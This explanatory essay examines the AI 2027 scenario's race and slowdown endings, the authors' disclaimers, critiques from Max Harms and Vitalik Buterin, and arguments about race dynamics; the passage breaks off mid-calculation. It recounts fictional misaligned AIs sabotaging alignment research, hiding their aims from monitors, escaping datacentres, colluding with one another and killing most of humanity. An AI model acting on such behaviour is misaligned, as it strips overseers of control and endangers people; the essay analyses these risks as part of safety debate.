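# Race or slowdown: what a two-ending AI scenario tells its readers, and what it leaves out

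## The two endings of AI 2027 and how they were written

AI 2027 is a story about the next few years of artificial intelligence. It begins in mid-2025 and moves forward almost month by month, until AI systems have taken over AI research and then surpassed humans at every kind of thinking. A small nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, published it on a dedicated website on 3 April 2025. The story splits in the October 2027 chapter, where a committee has to decide whether a company should keep using an AI that seems to be working against it, and the reader chooses the outcome. In the race ending, the company continues at full speed, and nearly everyone on Earth is dead by the end of 2030. In the slowdown ending, the company restricts and replaces the AI, which sets it back some months, and people keep control.

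*AI 2027* (Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, 2025) opens with the prediction that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI. In 2021 he wrote a blog post of predictions called "What 2026 Looks Like". He had meant to continue them to AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly what a person can), but he "chickened out" and stopped at 2026, as he put it in an introduction that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum. He resumed that plan with a team in *AI 2027*.

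Three other people worked on the content. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen founded the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean, then a Harvard student, handled the forecasts of computing power and security. Lifland told the podcast host Daniel Filan in AXRP's episode *50* (2026) that he wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, that Larsen joined around the middle of that year, and that another nine months of work followed. Alexander, a well-known blogger, joined late and part-time to make the drafts readable. He disclaims credit for the forecast itself in *Introducing AI 2027*, but Lifland thinks Alexander's rewriting was probably a very large part of why the scenario succeeded.

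About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people also informed the story. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, eight to fourteen people spend four hours acting out the arrival of AGI in each exercise. The exercises start in April 2027 in the story's timeline because the authors consider that the last period that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction". The story splits into its two endings six months later.

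### Scenario, forecast, recommendation

A scenario is a detailed story of one way the future could go, written to be plausible at each step. A forecast is a statement of what is likely to happen, and a recommendation is a statement of what someone should do, whether or not they are likely to do it. Someone might forecast that a friend will miss the train, recommend that the friend leave earlier, and write a scenario of the missed train that includes the platform number. Adding a detail like the platform number makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true.

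Kokotajlo calls AI 2027 a "scenario forecast". He told Lawfare in August 2026 that the team wrote down at each moment their best guess at the most likely continuation, rather than making up a story to be interesting. Lifland's account to AXRP is a little more guarded, and probably closer to what they did. He said they wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be at that level of detail, and that choosing the most likely event every time would have gone wrong. Suppose that each month has a 3% chance of some wild event. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome for each month will produce two years of calm, but the chance of at least one wild event in 24 months is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. Lifland suspects that the team should have put in more craziness than it did.

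The authors were more confident in the story's broad outline than in its details. On the large questions (when superhuman AI arrives, whether it is misaligned, how far the government gets involved), they tried to write what they thought most likely, though there is some argument over what "most likely" means for a date. They also had to choose details such as the AI's specific goals, and Lifland recalls that they thought the set they chose was perhaps 10% or 20% likely.

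Lifland said the scenario was worth writing because many people claimed AI might take over, but almost nobody had described in detail how that would happen. A concrete story gives critics specific events to dispute and reaches people who would never finish an abstract argument. The authors invited disagreement and offered $2,500 for any high-quality alternative scenario.

### The story up to October 2027

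The main players are two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. Kokotajlo and colleagues made up the names to avoid singling out real firms. OpenBrain's strategy is to build AIs that are good at AI research and then use them to build better ones. By early 2026 its model Agent-1 lets the company improve its algorithms 50% faster than its staff could alone. China is short of chips and gathers its AI researchers around DeepCent. In February 2027 Chinese spies keep the country in the race by stealing the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model.

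Agent-3 arrives in March. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders sped up thirtyfold. Its designers let it reason in long strings of numbers, while earlier models had to reason in written English. This makes it more capable and much harder to check. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are thinking at about fifty times human speed and together making a year of algorithmic progress every week.

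Agent-4 is misaligned: its goals differ from those its developers intended. OpenBrain trained it mostly to succeed at hard tasks and only a little to be honest, and could check its honesty only in narrow areas. As a result, Agent-4 pursues research and influence and treats the company's rules as an annoyance. It plans to build its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than the company.

OpenBrain barely detects this. Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when testers add random noise to it, as if it had been putting some of its effort into sabotage. Probes of its internal activity show it thinking about deception and takeover when it has no reason to. Each finding has an innocent explanation, but the safety team writes a memo asking the company to freeze Agent-4, go back to Agent-3 and build a more transparent model, even if it is less capable. The leadership hesitates because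 DeepCent is only two months behind.

In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House, which already disliked how much power one company had, sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials to manage OpenBrain. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up the American lead, unless the government sabotages the Chinese project or gets a treaty at the last minute. OpenBrain's chief executive pretends to be neutral and offers a compromise in which the company adds safety training and improves monitoring but continues at almost full speed.

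### The 6–4 vote and what follows it

Here the website has the heading "Choose Your Ending", with a green button for the slowdown and a red one for the race. The committee votes 6–4 in both endings, for the slowdown in one and for the race in the other. Two members would have to change sides to reverse the result, since a single switch would produce a tie. AI 2027 does not name the ten members or say how each of them voted.

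The two motions are not exact opposites. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes "to slow down and reassess", which is less than the researchers asked for, since OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running for a while under restraint. In the race ending, it votes "to continue internal use of Agent-4", which comes close to the chief executive's compromise, and some quick fixes then make the warning signs go away. AI 2027 explains the vote only in the slowdown ending, where it cites immense public pressure and the committee's own fears of misalignment. But both are already present in the chapters that the endings share, so they cannot explain why six members wanted to slow down in one ending and only four in the other.

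In the race ending, the fixes fail. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 with a single aim, to make the world safe for Agent-4, and Agent-5 makes itself indispensable first to OpenBrain and then to the government. By the end of 2027 it is a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, and people have probably had their last chance to control their own future. Life is good for a while, with a booming robot economy and cures for most diseases. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, arrange a peace treaty between their countries that really serves the AIs. In mid-2030 their joint successor, Consensus-1, finds the remaining humans in its way. It kills almost all of them with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors.

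In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share, brings in several dozen outside experts, catches the copies contradicting one another and shuts Agent-4 down. It then builds Safer-1, a weaker model that reasons in readable English. Safer-2, which has the intended goals, follows, and by April 2028 OpenBrain has the superintelligent Safer-4. Meanwhile, the President makes the trailing American companies sell OpenBrain most of their computing power, and OpenBrain regains its lead. China's AI is still misaligned, and Safer-4 makes a deal with it without the Chinese government's knowledge. By 2030 a bloodless coup has brought elections to China, and countries are joining a world government under obvious American control. AI 2027 leaves open whether the Oversight Committee ever gives up its power over the AIs.

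### Which ending came first

According to the PDF edition of AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario forwards from the present. They asked what would happen next, wrote that period, and repeated this until they reached an end. Then they scrapped the draft and started again, which they did many times. They say they were not aiming at any particular ending, and they arrived at the race ending. Only afterwards did they go back to October 2027 and write a second continuation, because they "wanted to also depict a more hopeful way things could end".

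The AI Futures Project wrote the two endings, which share the same history up to October 2027, by different rules. The race ending follows the path from there that seemed most plausible to them. For the slowdown ending, their website explains, they chose what "would most likely instead lead to an outcome where humans remain in control". The slowdown ending is therefore their guess at the likeliest path on the condition that humans are still in control at the end.

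The slowdown ending assumes a good outcome and works out how it might come about. It therefore doesn't show that the committee's vote would decide whether people survive, though readers who compare the two endings will naturally take it that way. If two committee members changed their minds, the most likely result might be one that neither ending describes, in which OpenBrain slows down for a few months and loses control anyway. Lifland came close to granting this on AXRP. When Filan asked whether humanity gets luckier than it should at several points in the slowdown ending, he agreed, and said all the authors would accept that the people in that ending could not have been very confident of things going well.

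Filan also asked Lifland why AI 2027 has a second ending if the team thought the race more likely. Lifland was speaking sixteen months after publication and had to search his memory for the main reasons. One was that it seemed worth asking what success would look like if it happened, and which decisions separated it from failure. Another was that readers of a single ending might have thought the team more certain of doom than it was, and two endings would appeal to a wider range of people. The first reason fits what the team wrote in 2025. The second is sensible, but it concerns readers rather than predictive accuracy, the goal stated on the website.

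The slowdown ending was also a second choice. For some time the team tried to write a good ending that did not depend on solving alignment (the problem of giving an AI the goals its developers intend) in two or three months. In that version, the American and Chinese projects would both stop when they saw flagrant misalignment, the two governments would sign a treaty, and researchers would then have anywhere from one to twenty years to solve the problem. Lifland said the team could not make this feel realistic because of the geopolitics, and he considers the failure informative. It is some evidence that a long pause is hard to get, but it is only as reliable as the team's judgment of what governments will do.

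### The disclaimers and where a reader meets them

AI 2027 has warnings in several places, and how many a reader sees depends on the edition and on which boxes they open. The first is near the top of the website, in one of four boxes under the opening lines. In that box, titled "What is this?", the AI Futures Project states that AI 2027 "is not a recommendation or exhortation. Our goal is predictive accuracy."

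In a footnote to that last sentence, the authors observe that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation, hoping that the prophecy will fulfil itself. The authors insist that they are not doing this, and add that "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". A commenter called S.K. quotes these lines against a critic in *se gyges response to ai 2027*, an exchange on LessWrong. Read literally, the hope covers everything the authors depict, including the green ending. It is also easy to miss. A writer in Reboot's *the future is constructed not predicted* complained that the authors had buried it in a footnote inside an information box, which is where it appears.

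On 22 November 2025 the authors added a note to the introduction, "to prevent misunderstandings", saying that they do not know exactly when AGI will arrive. When they published, 2027 was their modal year, the single most likely one. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later because the forecast had a long tail of late possibilities. Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028. The scenario had included this caveat from the start, but in places such as the first footnote. In April 2025 *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already expressed the wish that the caveat were more visible, and predicted that people would look back on the story and call it too fast. Lifland now thinks the title did a lot to focus attention on 2027.

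The fullest disclaimer is at the fork, in an expandable box just above "Choose Your Ending". The box is titled "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation", so readers can see the main point without opening it. Inside, AI 2027 explains the order in which its endings were written and states that its authors "do not endorse many of the choices made in either branch", without listing which ones. The disclaimer is harder to find in the PDF, where the box is Appendix M, with a one-line pointer at the fork, and the preface has no statement that the scenario is not a recommendation.

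The last warning comes after the final chapter of the slowdown ending, under a heading that begins "Reminder that this scenario is a forecast". AI 2027 says there that this ending "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions". The authors call it their best guess at how the world might muddle through, given luck, some rude awakenings, and decent people winning the power struggles, but they do not think anyone should aim for it. They suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI are aiming for something like it anyway, and ask both companies to write out their own version in about ten pages. In the PDF, the race ending has no such reminder after it, presumably because no one would mistake that ending for a recommendation.

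In a box at the fork, AI 2027 says its authors think the "slowdown" choice in the committee's vote is better than the "race" choice, and gives this as an example of the choices in the story that they endorse. The endorsement covers only the committee's choice in October 2027, not what OpenBrain and the President do in the months after. The authors promised later work on their own preferred policy, which would be "quite different from what is depicted here". That work came out in July 2026 as AI 2040. Kokotajlo described it to Lawfare as a recommendation, not a prediction, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that it calls for an international deal to avoid the race altogether.

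## What differs between the branches besides the vote

After the committee votes, the two endings differ in almost every respect, and only some of the differences follow from the vote. The table compares the main differences. Its details come from the AI Futures Project's text, except for the race ending's date for superintelligence, which comes from the discussion on AXRP.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
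|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 | Stays in use after quick fixes and designs its successor, Agent-5 | Loses its shared memory; OpenBrain catches it lying and shuts it down |
| Alignment researchers | About ten inside the project | Several dozen outsiders join in October, hundreds more by January |
| Speed of AI research, relative to humans alone | 70 times in October, then faster with Agent-5 | 70 times, then 20, then 200 by February 2028 |
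| OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power | 20%, with no takeover of rivals' chips | 20%, then 50% from November |
| Lead over China | Two months in October, three in November | Gone by December, narrowly regained by February |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Who holds power at the end | Consensus-1, the joint successor of two misaligned AIs | The Oversight Committee, perhaps for good |
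| Humanity | Almost everyone dies in mid-2030 | Survives in great wealth, under a world government that the US controls |

These dates come from the scenario, and its authors have since moved their forecasts back. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 did. The gaps between the dates matter more than the dates themselves when comparing the endings.

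### How slow the slowdown is

Superintelligence comes about two months after the vote in the race ending and about six months after it in the slowdown ending, so slowing down delays OpenBrain by about four months. In *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, which is thirty times as long.

Research stays fast throughout those four months. With Agent-4, OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 70 times as fast as its staff could alone. Safer-1 reduces this to 20 times. By January 2028, three months after the vote, Safer-2 roughly matches the October version of Agent-4. In February, Safer-3 reaches 200 times, almost three times the speed before the vote.

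In November of the slowdown ending, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to push through a sale of rivals' computing power. This leaves OpenBrain with five times as much computing power as DeepCent. The sale is meant to protect OpenBrain's lead, which the safety work is using up. In the race ending, OpenBrain stays ahead without such a sale. Its share of the world's chips is therefore two and a half times as large in the slowdown ending as in the race ending.

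In the slowdown ending, Safer-3 offers the President three strategies in February 2028: keep the AIs bottled up, race hard, or make a deal with China. He chooses to race hard, under the slogan "We win, they lose", a phrase from the investor Marc Andreessen. The US and China then set up special economic zones where AIs can build robot factories without the usual red tape. American production should reach a million robots a month by the middle of 2028. In the race ending, the zones reach that figure only at the end of the year. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of machine, but the robot economy clearly doesn't grow more slowly in the slowdown ending. By late 2028 the two worlds are so alike that the AI Futures Project describes them in the same words. Economic growth is "stratospheric", and AIs in government manage the job losses "so adroitly that people are happy to be replaced".

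"Slowdown" is a fair name for what happens to AI research between October 2027 and January 2028, but from February on, the slowdown ending is about a race with a different AI in it. In the name's defense, the delay does seem to have come when it mattered, because OpenBrain used it to replace a hostile AI before that AI could design its own successor. If so, people in this ending are saved less by the length of the delay than by what OpenBrain managed to do during it, which the vote could not guarantee.

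### What the vote buys and what luck adds

Some of the good news in the slowdown ending does follow from the vote: the restraints on Agent-4, the outside experts and the switch to a more readable design. OpenBrain can also spend much more of its computing power on alignment training, for example 40% instead of 1%. In the race ending, the company keeps ignoring the alignment team's urgent memos.

The slowdown ending also depends on how the world responds. The isolated copies of Agent-4 have to contradict one another in ways their questioners can catch. According to a footnote, OpenBrain uses Agent-4 to help train its replacement, Safer-1, because the staff think they can keep Agent-4 under control, and they have to be right. The heads of the rival companies have to accept token payments without going to court. China, which is considering war and was already preparing to invade Taiwan, has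 to hold back. Above all, OpenBrain has to find a way to train an AI to have the intended goals between November and January.

In the race ending, Agent-4 faces much the same problem, since it wants a more capable successor that will serve its interests. It succeeds at the first attempt. Filan asked on AXRP whether alignment shouldn't be hard for AIs too, if it is so hard for people. Lifland answered that there is probably some correlation, but that Agent-4 can put perhaps a thousand times as much thought into the problem as the human researchers can, or more. This is a good reason to expect Agent-4 to succeed, but also a reason to doubt that a group of people with a weaker AI would succeed in about two months. AI 2027 replies in an appendix that AIs do most of the thinking and all of the coding in the slowdown ending too. It accepts that hundreds of top researchers would need many years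 without AI help.

Nobody knows how long alignment would take. AI 2027 has numerical forecasts of computing power and of the speed of AI progress, but Lifland told AXRP that it had nothing similar for alignment. The closest thing was a list of goals that an AI might end up with. Agent-4 is misaligned mostly because the team's median view when they started was that it would be, and Lifland described himself as generally confused about the chance that alignment would go well. He has since tried a very simple model, in which the chance depends on how much computing power goes to alignment and how good the leaders' decisions are. AI 2027 is therefore based on hardly any modelling of alignment, the main thing that separates success from failure in its two endings.

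The characters can't tell whether they have been lucky either. When Safer-4 arrives in April 2028, AIs have written most of the tests and most of the argument that it is safe. The alignment team knows that if Safer-4 is misaligned, they will find out too late. Some of them beg for more time and don't get it. Things turn out fine only because this ending was written as one in which people keep control. In the race ending, most people in 2029 also believe, wrongly, that alignment has been solved.

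The slowdown ending also needs a small group of people to behave well. In November 2027 the Oversight Committee grows to include five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. A few of them fantasise about taking over the world. Conscience and fear of betrayal by their allies hold them back, and so do institutional checks. Every member can read the logs of every other member's conversations with the AIs, and the design that makes the AIs' misaligned thoughts visible also exposes secret loyalties. Voting to slow down does not make committee members more trustworthy, but it raises the stakes if they aren't, because the measures that follow put half of the world's AI computing power under their control.

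### Two choices and two results

The committee can slow down or race, and people can keep control or lose it. That makes four combinations, and AI 2027 has endings for two of them.

| | People keep control | People lose control |
|---|---|---|
| The committee slows down | The slowdown ending | No ending; Max Harms's objections point here |
| The committee races | No ending; Vitalik Buterin argues that it is possible | The race ending |

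The two endings differ in both the committee's choice and the result, so a reader who compares them can't tell how much the choice contributed. Suppose, as an invented example, that people keep control with probability 0.4 if the committee slows down and 0.2 if it races. Slowing down would then raise the chance of keeping control by 20 percentage points, but a reader who judged from the two endings alone could think it raised the chance from 0 to 100 percent.

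The other 80 points come from which worlds the authors chose to describe. Of these, 60 are there because the slowdown ending is one of the 40 good worlds that follow a slowdown rather than one of the 60 bad ones. The remaining 20 are there because the race ending is one of the 80 bad worlds that follow a race rather than one of the 20 good ones. If *s* is the chance of keeping control after slowing down and *r* is the chance after racing, then

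1 = (*s* − *r*) + (1 − *s*) + *r*

and only *s* − *r* is the effect of the vote. With these invented numbers, slowing down doubles the chance of keeping control, and people still lose control more often than not. A committee member would want to know both things, and couldn't learn either from the endings.

### Slowing down and losing control anyway

In MIRI's critique of AI 2027, Max Harms calls the race ending the only realistic path and writes that the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". He doesn't hold this against the authors. He considers the slowdown ending an exercise in hope, a kind of writing he has done himself, and wants readers to know that.

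Some of his reasons are about whether anyone would slow down. He doubts that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment so seriously, because they are used to leading people and would ask for better oversight rather than a different kind of mind. If he is right, the committee is less likely to vote for a slowdown, but we learn little about what would happen if it did. Three of his other objections are relevant to that question.

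The simplest objection to slowing down is that a country that rolls back its models will be overtaken. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent does catch up, and OpenBrain gets ahead again only because the President has given it many more chips. Harms expects China to have better algorithms than the story gives it, perhaps good enough to make up for its lack of hardware by August 2027. In that case, the extra chips might not be enough for OpenBrain to regain the lead.

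He also thinks that Agent-4 would see the vote coming, because it would have read AI 2027 and would know that an oversight committee might shut it down. So it would copy itself out of the company's datacentres and set up switches that trigger if anyone shuts it down. It might also look for a government willing to host it, such as India, Russia or Saudi Arabia. The authors considered escape and thought it unlikely. As Lifland explained on AXRP, an escaped AI would have few chips and might get caught, while one that stays can take over the company and then the government. But that reasoning suits an AI whose company still trusts it. After a vote to slow down, Agent-4 is roughly in the situation where Lifland said the case for escaping is probably strongest, when an AI can't align its successor to itself and is "kind of screwed either way".

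A footnote to the race ending strengthens Harms's case. In it, the AI Futures Project estimates that Agent-4 could "more than likely" find flaws in the servers it runs on, gain control of some of them, and perhaps decide what the human teams see. In the slowdown ending, the same AI lets the staff lock its memory, retrieve copies of it from one and two weeks earlier, and question them in isolation. The only explanation given is that Agent-4 behaves because people are now more vigilant. It seems odd that vigilance would be enough, given that Agent-4 had run the company's cybersecurity until then.

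Harms's remaining objection is to how OpenBrain arrives at Safer-2. The company trains many models, reads their reasoning to see what is wrong with them, and tries again. It avoids rewarding any model for reasoning that merely looks nice. But repeatedly choosing the models that seem safest can still favour those that hide their aims best, and Harms wishes the scenario had made this danger clearer. How serious it is depends on how many rounds of selection there are and how hard it is for a model to plot in readable English without anyone noticing. The worry is real, though the objection about escape seems stronger.

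Harms gives no probability, and "miracles" could mean one chance in five or one in a thousand. Still, if Agent-4 is as capable as the race ending makes it, a four-month slowdown would probably end in loss of control. Harms wants a much longer slowdown rather than a race, probably through a global moratorium, and thinks a world that reached 2050 without handing the planet over to AI would probably be safe.

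### Racing and keeping control

One way people could race and keep control is if the AI turns out to have the intended goals. The AI Futures Project reports, from personal conversations, that most people at the leading AI companies seem to expect this and don't think they will need to slow down at all. AI 2027 rules it out before the vote, because Agent-4 is already misaligned in the chapters that the endings share. Readers know this, but the committee has only inconclusive evidence, so its estimate of the chance of keeping control after racing has to include the chance that Agent-4 is harmless.

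Another possibility is that the AI is misaligned but can't defeat everyone else. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, argues for this possibility in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He objects that the leading AI in the story gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves barely changes. Yet the same story has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

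Buterin considers how people could defend themselves against the race ending's biological attack. Cleaner air might cut the transmission of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. Continuous genetic sequencing of the environment would make it hard for a new pathogen to spread unnoticed. He expects computer security to favour defenders in the long run, since developers with good AI can find bugs before they release their code. People would also have their own loyal AIs to protect them from manipulation.

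Buterin himself says that defences protecting more than a small community depend on three conditions. Local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control must run physical security. The AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once. And it must not dominate information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. In the race ending, at least two of these conditions have failed by 2029. Misaligned AIs have spread through the American and Chinese militaries, merged into Consensus-1, which has no rival, and completely captured government and media. Buterin would like the second-strongest AI to install air filters, but in this ending that AI was DeepCent's, and it took part in the plot.

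Buterin makes a good case that a race need not leave people in the position they are in by 2030 in the race ending, if different groups control several AIs of similar strength and build defences early. He doesn't show that people already in that position could have saved themselves. Lifland told AXRP that the authors now think a close race between companies is more likely than a single clear leader, which moves them some way towards the first of Buterin's conditions. But having several AIs helps only if some of them are trustworthy, and Lifland thinks that several misaligned AIs could probably cooperate, though he is unsure.

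The timing is also a problem for Buterin. In the race ending, the AI attacks about two and a half years after superintelligence arrives, and it waits because it loses almost nothing by waiting. If people used that time to install defences such as filters and sensors everywhere, the AI would have a reason to strike sooner or sabotage the work.

Even where Buterin's argument succeeds, it is mostly about survival. He hopes that the risk of an attack partly failing would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. People living under such an AI are alive, but it's not clear that they are in control, so part of his case falls outside the grid. He also doesn't recommend racing. In *My response to AI 2027* he writes that superintelligence would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty, and that an American rush to beat China makes things more dangerous.

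In the invented example, Harms's objections lower *s* and Buterin's argument raises *r*. Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of keeping control at 0.1 after slowing down and 0.05 after racing, so the vote is worth 5 percentage points. An optimist about defences might say 0.6 and 0.5, since the filters and sensors would help after a slowdown too, which makes the vote worth 10. The two would disagree about how much danger everyone is in but agree that the vote matters less than the endings suggest. Five points would still be ample reason to vote for the slowdown, because everyone's life is at stake, but most of the danger would remain.

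### Whether the contrast was good against bad

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) opens by recalling that *AI 2027* predicted the race between AI companies would lead to "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". Extinction is the race ending. Concentration of power must be the slowdown ending, which the project had introduced fifteen months earlier as the more hopeful one. *AI 2040* presents both as results of racing, which fits the events of the slowdown ending from February 2028 onwards.

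The word "irreversible" goes further than the 2025 text. An appendix to AI 2027 describes two futures for the Oversight Committee and calls both plausible. In one, members who favour democracy alert Congress or the press, and power spreads beyond the committee. In the other, the committee keeps its power indefinitely, either because the ambitious members win or because members with something to hide fear what superintelligent investigators might find. AI 2027 also describes the long run as likely to be very positive for most people, compared with what they could have hoped for in 2025. The 2026 description keeps only the second future. It is closer to what the AI Futures Project argues in the newer scenario, where even companies that align their AIs leave a tiny group, or one person, in command of the world's only army of superintelligences for some months.

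But the authors were already aware of the problem in 2025. A footnote in the race ending borrows the term "Conditioners" from C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, where it means the people who will one day be able to shape all later generations as they please. The AI Futures Project applies it to Agent-4 and its Chinese counterparts, and adds that in the slowdown ending the Conditioners are the Oversight Committee. That ending also contains other worrying details. The public version of Safer-4 has secret instructions to improve people's opinion of AI, the superintelligent advisers on people's phones try to answer honestly "except on certain topics", and there is a surveillance system that some would call dystopian.

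China does worst in the slowdown ending. Its own AI makes a secret deal with Safer-4, accepting an American puppet state in Beijing in return for a few extra percent of the resources in space, and the AIs on both sides then spend years planning the coup of 2030. Buterin describes this ending as utopia "from the US perspective", a qualification that seems fair, and the race ending as annihilation from any human's perspective.

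The slowdown ending is still better than the race ending. People who live under the committee are alive and mostly comfortable, and in one of the two futures from 2025 they get their power back. This justifies the authors' preference for the slowdown vote. But the grid's column for keeping control includes both a future governed by the public and one governed by perhaps a dozen people, and the October 2027 vote doesn't determine which one happens.

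## Whether racing and slowing down are the only choices

At the fork in AI 2027, the reader can press a green button or a red one. An obvious complaint is that this is a false dichotomy. A false dichotomy wrongly treats two alternatives as exhaustive, meaning there is no third, or as exclusive, meaning nobody can have both. The alternatives in "Either we drive to the airport or we miss the flight" are not exhaustive if there is a train, and those in "A restaurant is either cheap or good" are not exclusive, because some restaurants are both.

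Presenting two alternatives becomes a fallacy when someone draws a conclusion that wrongly assumes there are no others. "We can't miss the flight, so we have to drive" only works if there is no train, and "we want good food, so it won't be cheap" only works if no restaurant is both. A host who offers tea or coffee when there is also juice in the fridge hasn't reasoned badly, because the host isn't drawing a conclusion from the two options.

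American politicians argue about AI in both of these ways. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), collects examples. Vice President Vance worried that if America paused to work on safety, Americans could "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." He presented racing as the only alternative to Chinese domination. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to saddle developers with European-style regulation, as if a country had to choose between speed and regulation.

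AI 2027 does not argue that racing and slowing down are the only choices. The AI Futures Project calls the story "one of many possible futures", says it explored many other branches while writing it, and invites readers to write their own branch from the point where they think the story first goes wrong. So the complaint can only be about what the format suggests, with its two buttons, two colours and two names that sound like opposites.

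Some characters do argue by elimination. The opponents of a slowdown rule out sabotage and a last-minute treaty as extreme and unlikely, so they want to carry on. This isn't a fallacy, since they consider other options and give a reason for dismissing them, though the reason may be wrong.

The AI Futures Project's scenario includes several other options, but nobody takes them. In August 2027, American diplomats sketch an arms control treaty and the Pentagon draws up plans to attack Chinese datacentres, while Chinese overtures about a treaty lead nowhere. In November of the race ending, China is three months behind and its leader offers "unprecedented concessions" for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning, and he agrees. In December of the slowdown ending, when the two countries are level, diplomats debate five options: doing nothing, going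 to war, pausing AI development, merging the two research programmes, or setting up an international regulator. They do nothing, mainly because neither government wants to appear to give in.

A deal therefore fails both when America is ahead and when the two sides are level. This is a forecast about two governments, and other people might forecast differently, though a reader could easily conclude from it that no deal is possible.

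### The case that the choice is nearly binary

A rival close behind leaves little room for half measures. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *f* of its normal speed, while the rival keeps going at the speed the leader used to have. The rival catches up after

*t* = *L* / (1 − *f*)

months. OpenBrain has a two-month lead, so it could stop completely for two months, go at half speed for four, or go at nine-tenths of its speed for twenty. But by the time the rival draws level, the leader has given up (1 − *f*)*t* months of progress, which always equals *L*. OpenBrain can take its caution all at once or spread it out, and either way the total is two months. DeepCent has less computing power and moves more slowly than this, which would stretch the budget somewhat.

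Whether OpenBrain must choose between racing and slowing down depends on how long it takes to make the AI safe. With a two-month lead, the company can be careful and still stay ahead if the work takes six weeks. If it takes five years, the company must either keep using an AI it can't trust or let a rival overtake it, unless someone can get the rivals to stop too.

*Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an older post on Alexander's blog, makes another argument, based on thresholds. A country either has nuclear weapons or it doesn't, whereas countries without stealth bombers just had slightly worse planes. Nobody asks who won the electricity race, because every developed country ended up with electricity. According to the post, AI resembles the stealth bomber unless it starts to improve itself so quickly that a country six months behind could become hopelessly outclassed overnight.

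AI 2027, which Alexander later helped to write, describes something close to that. In the critique from MIRI, Max Harms praises it for concentrating on recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build better AIs. This matters because a gap that hardly matters in ordinary times could be decisive during a few months of very fast progress. If an AI's capability doubles every two months, a rival two months behind has half the leader's capability. If it doubles every week, the same rival has about 1/256 of it.

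But if the argument from thresholds is right, winning is also more dangerous. Alexander points out that if an AI leaps from slightly above human level to godlike powers, nobody gets a chance to debug it on the way. Anyone who believes in the threshold therefore has the strongest reason to care about alignment. Alexander also criticizes the inconsistency of people who dismiss alignment because AI is just another technology, then refuse to delay because there is a race to win.

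Some writers claim more broadly that only two futures are plausible. In one, AI progress slows, because it hits a natural limit or because people stop it. In the other, superintelligence changes everything. They rule out a stable middle in which AI is enormously powerful but today's laws and markets carry on. They may be right about the futures, but it doesn't follow that there are only two policies, because many different policies could lead to the same future.

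Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes three futures instead of two. Progress might stall, which the company considers unlikely. AIs might do most of the research while people still choose its direction and judge the results, which Anthropic thinks the evidence points to. Or AIs might build their successors without people. The second future may well be just a stage on the way to the third, as someone who believes in only two futures could argue, but policies that make that stage longer or safer would still be worth having.

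### Whether it is a race at all

Many people are building AI as fast as they can, but Grace (2026), who writes for the research group AI Impacts, argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that this doesn't make speed the best strategy, even for someone who is purely selfish. In one of Grace's examples, chess champions play furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. In another, cities drag giant wooden horses through their gates because their enemies are doing the same, without knowing whether each horse holds treasure or soldiers. People use the race to justify putting others at great risk and giving up on coordination. Both justifications require that the incentives reward speed, not just that everyone is hurrying.

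To see what the argument depends on, suppose a country values building the first superintelligence at 100 if it is loyal to its makers, a rival building a loyal one first at 40, and a disloyal one at 0, whoever builds it. The country has a 75% chance of finishing first if it goes fast and a 25% chance if it goes carefully. If the AI turns out loyal, going fast is worth 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 40 = 85, and going carefully is worth 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 40 = 55.

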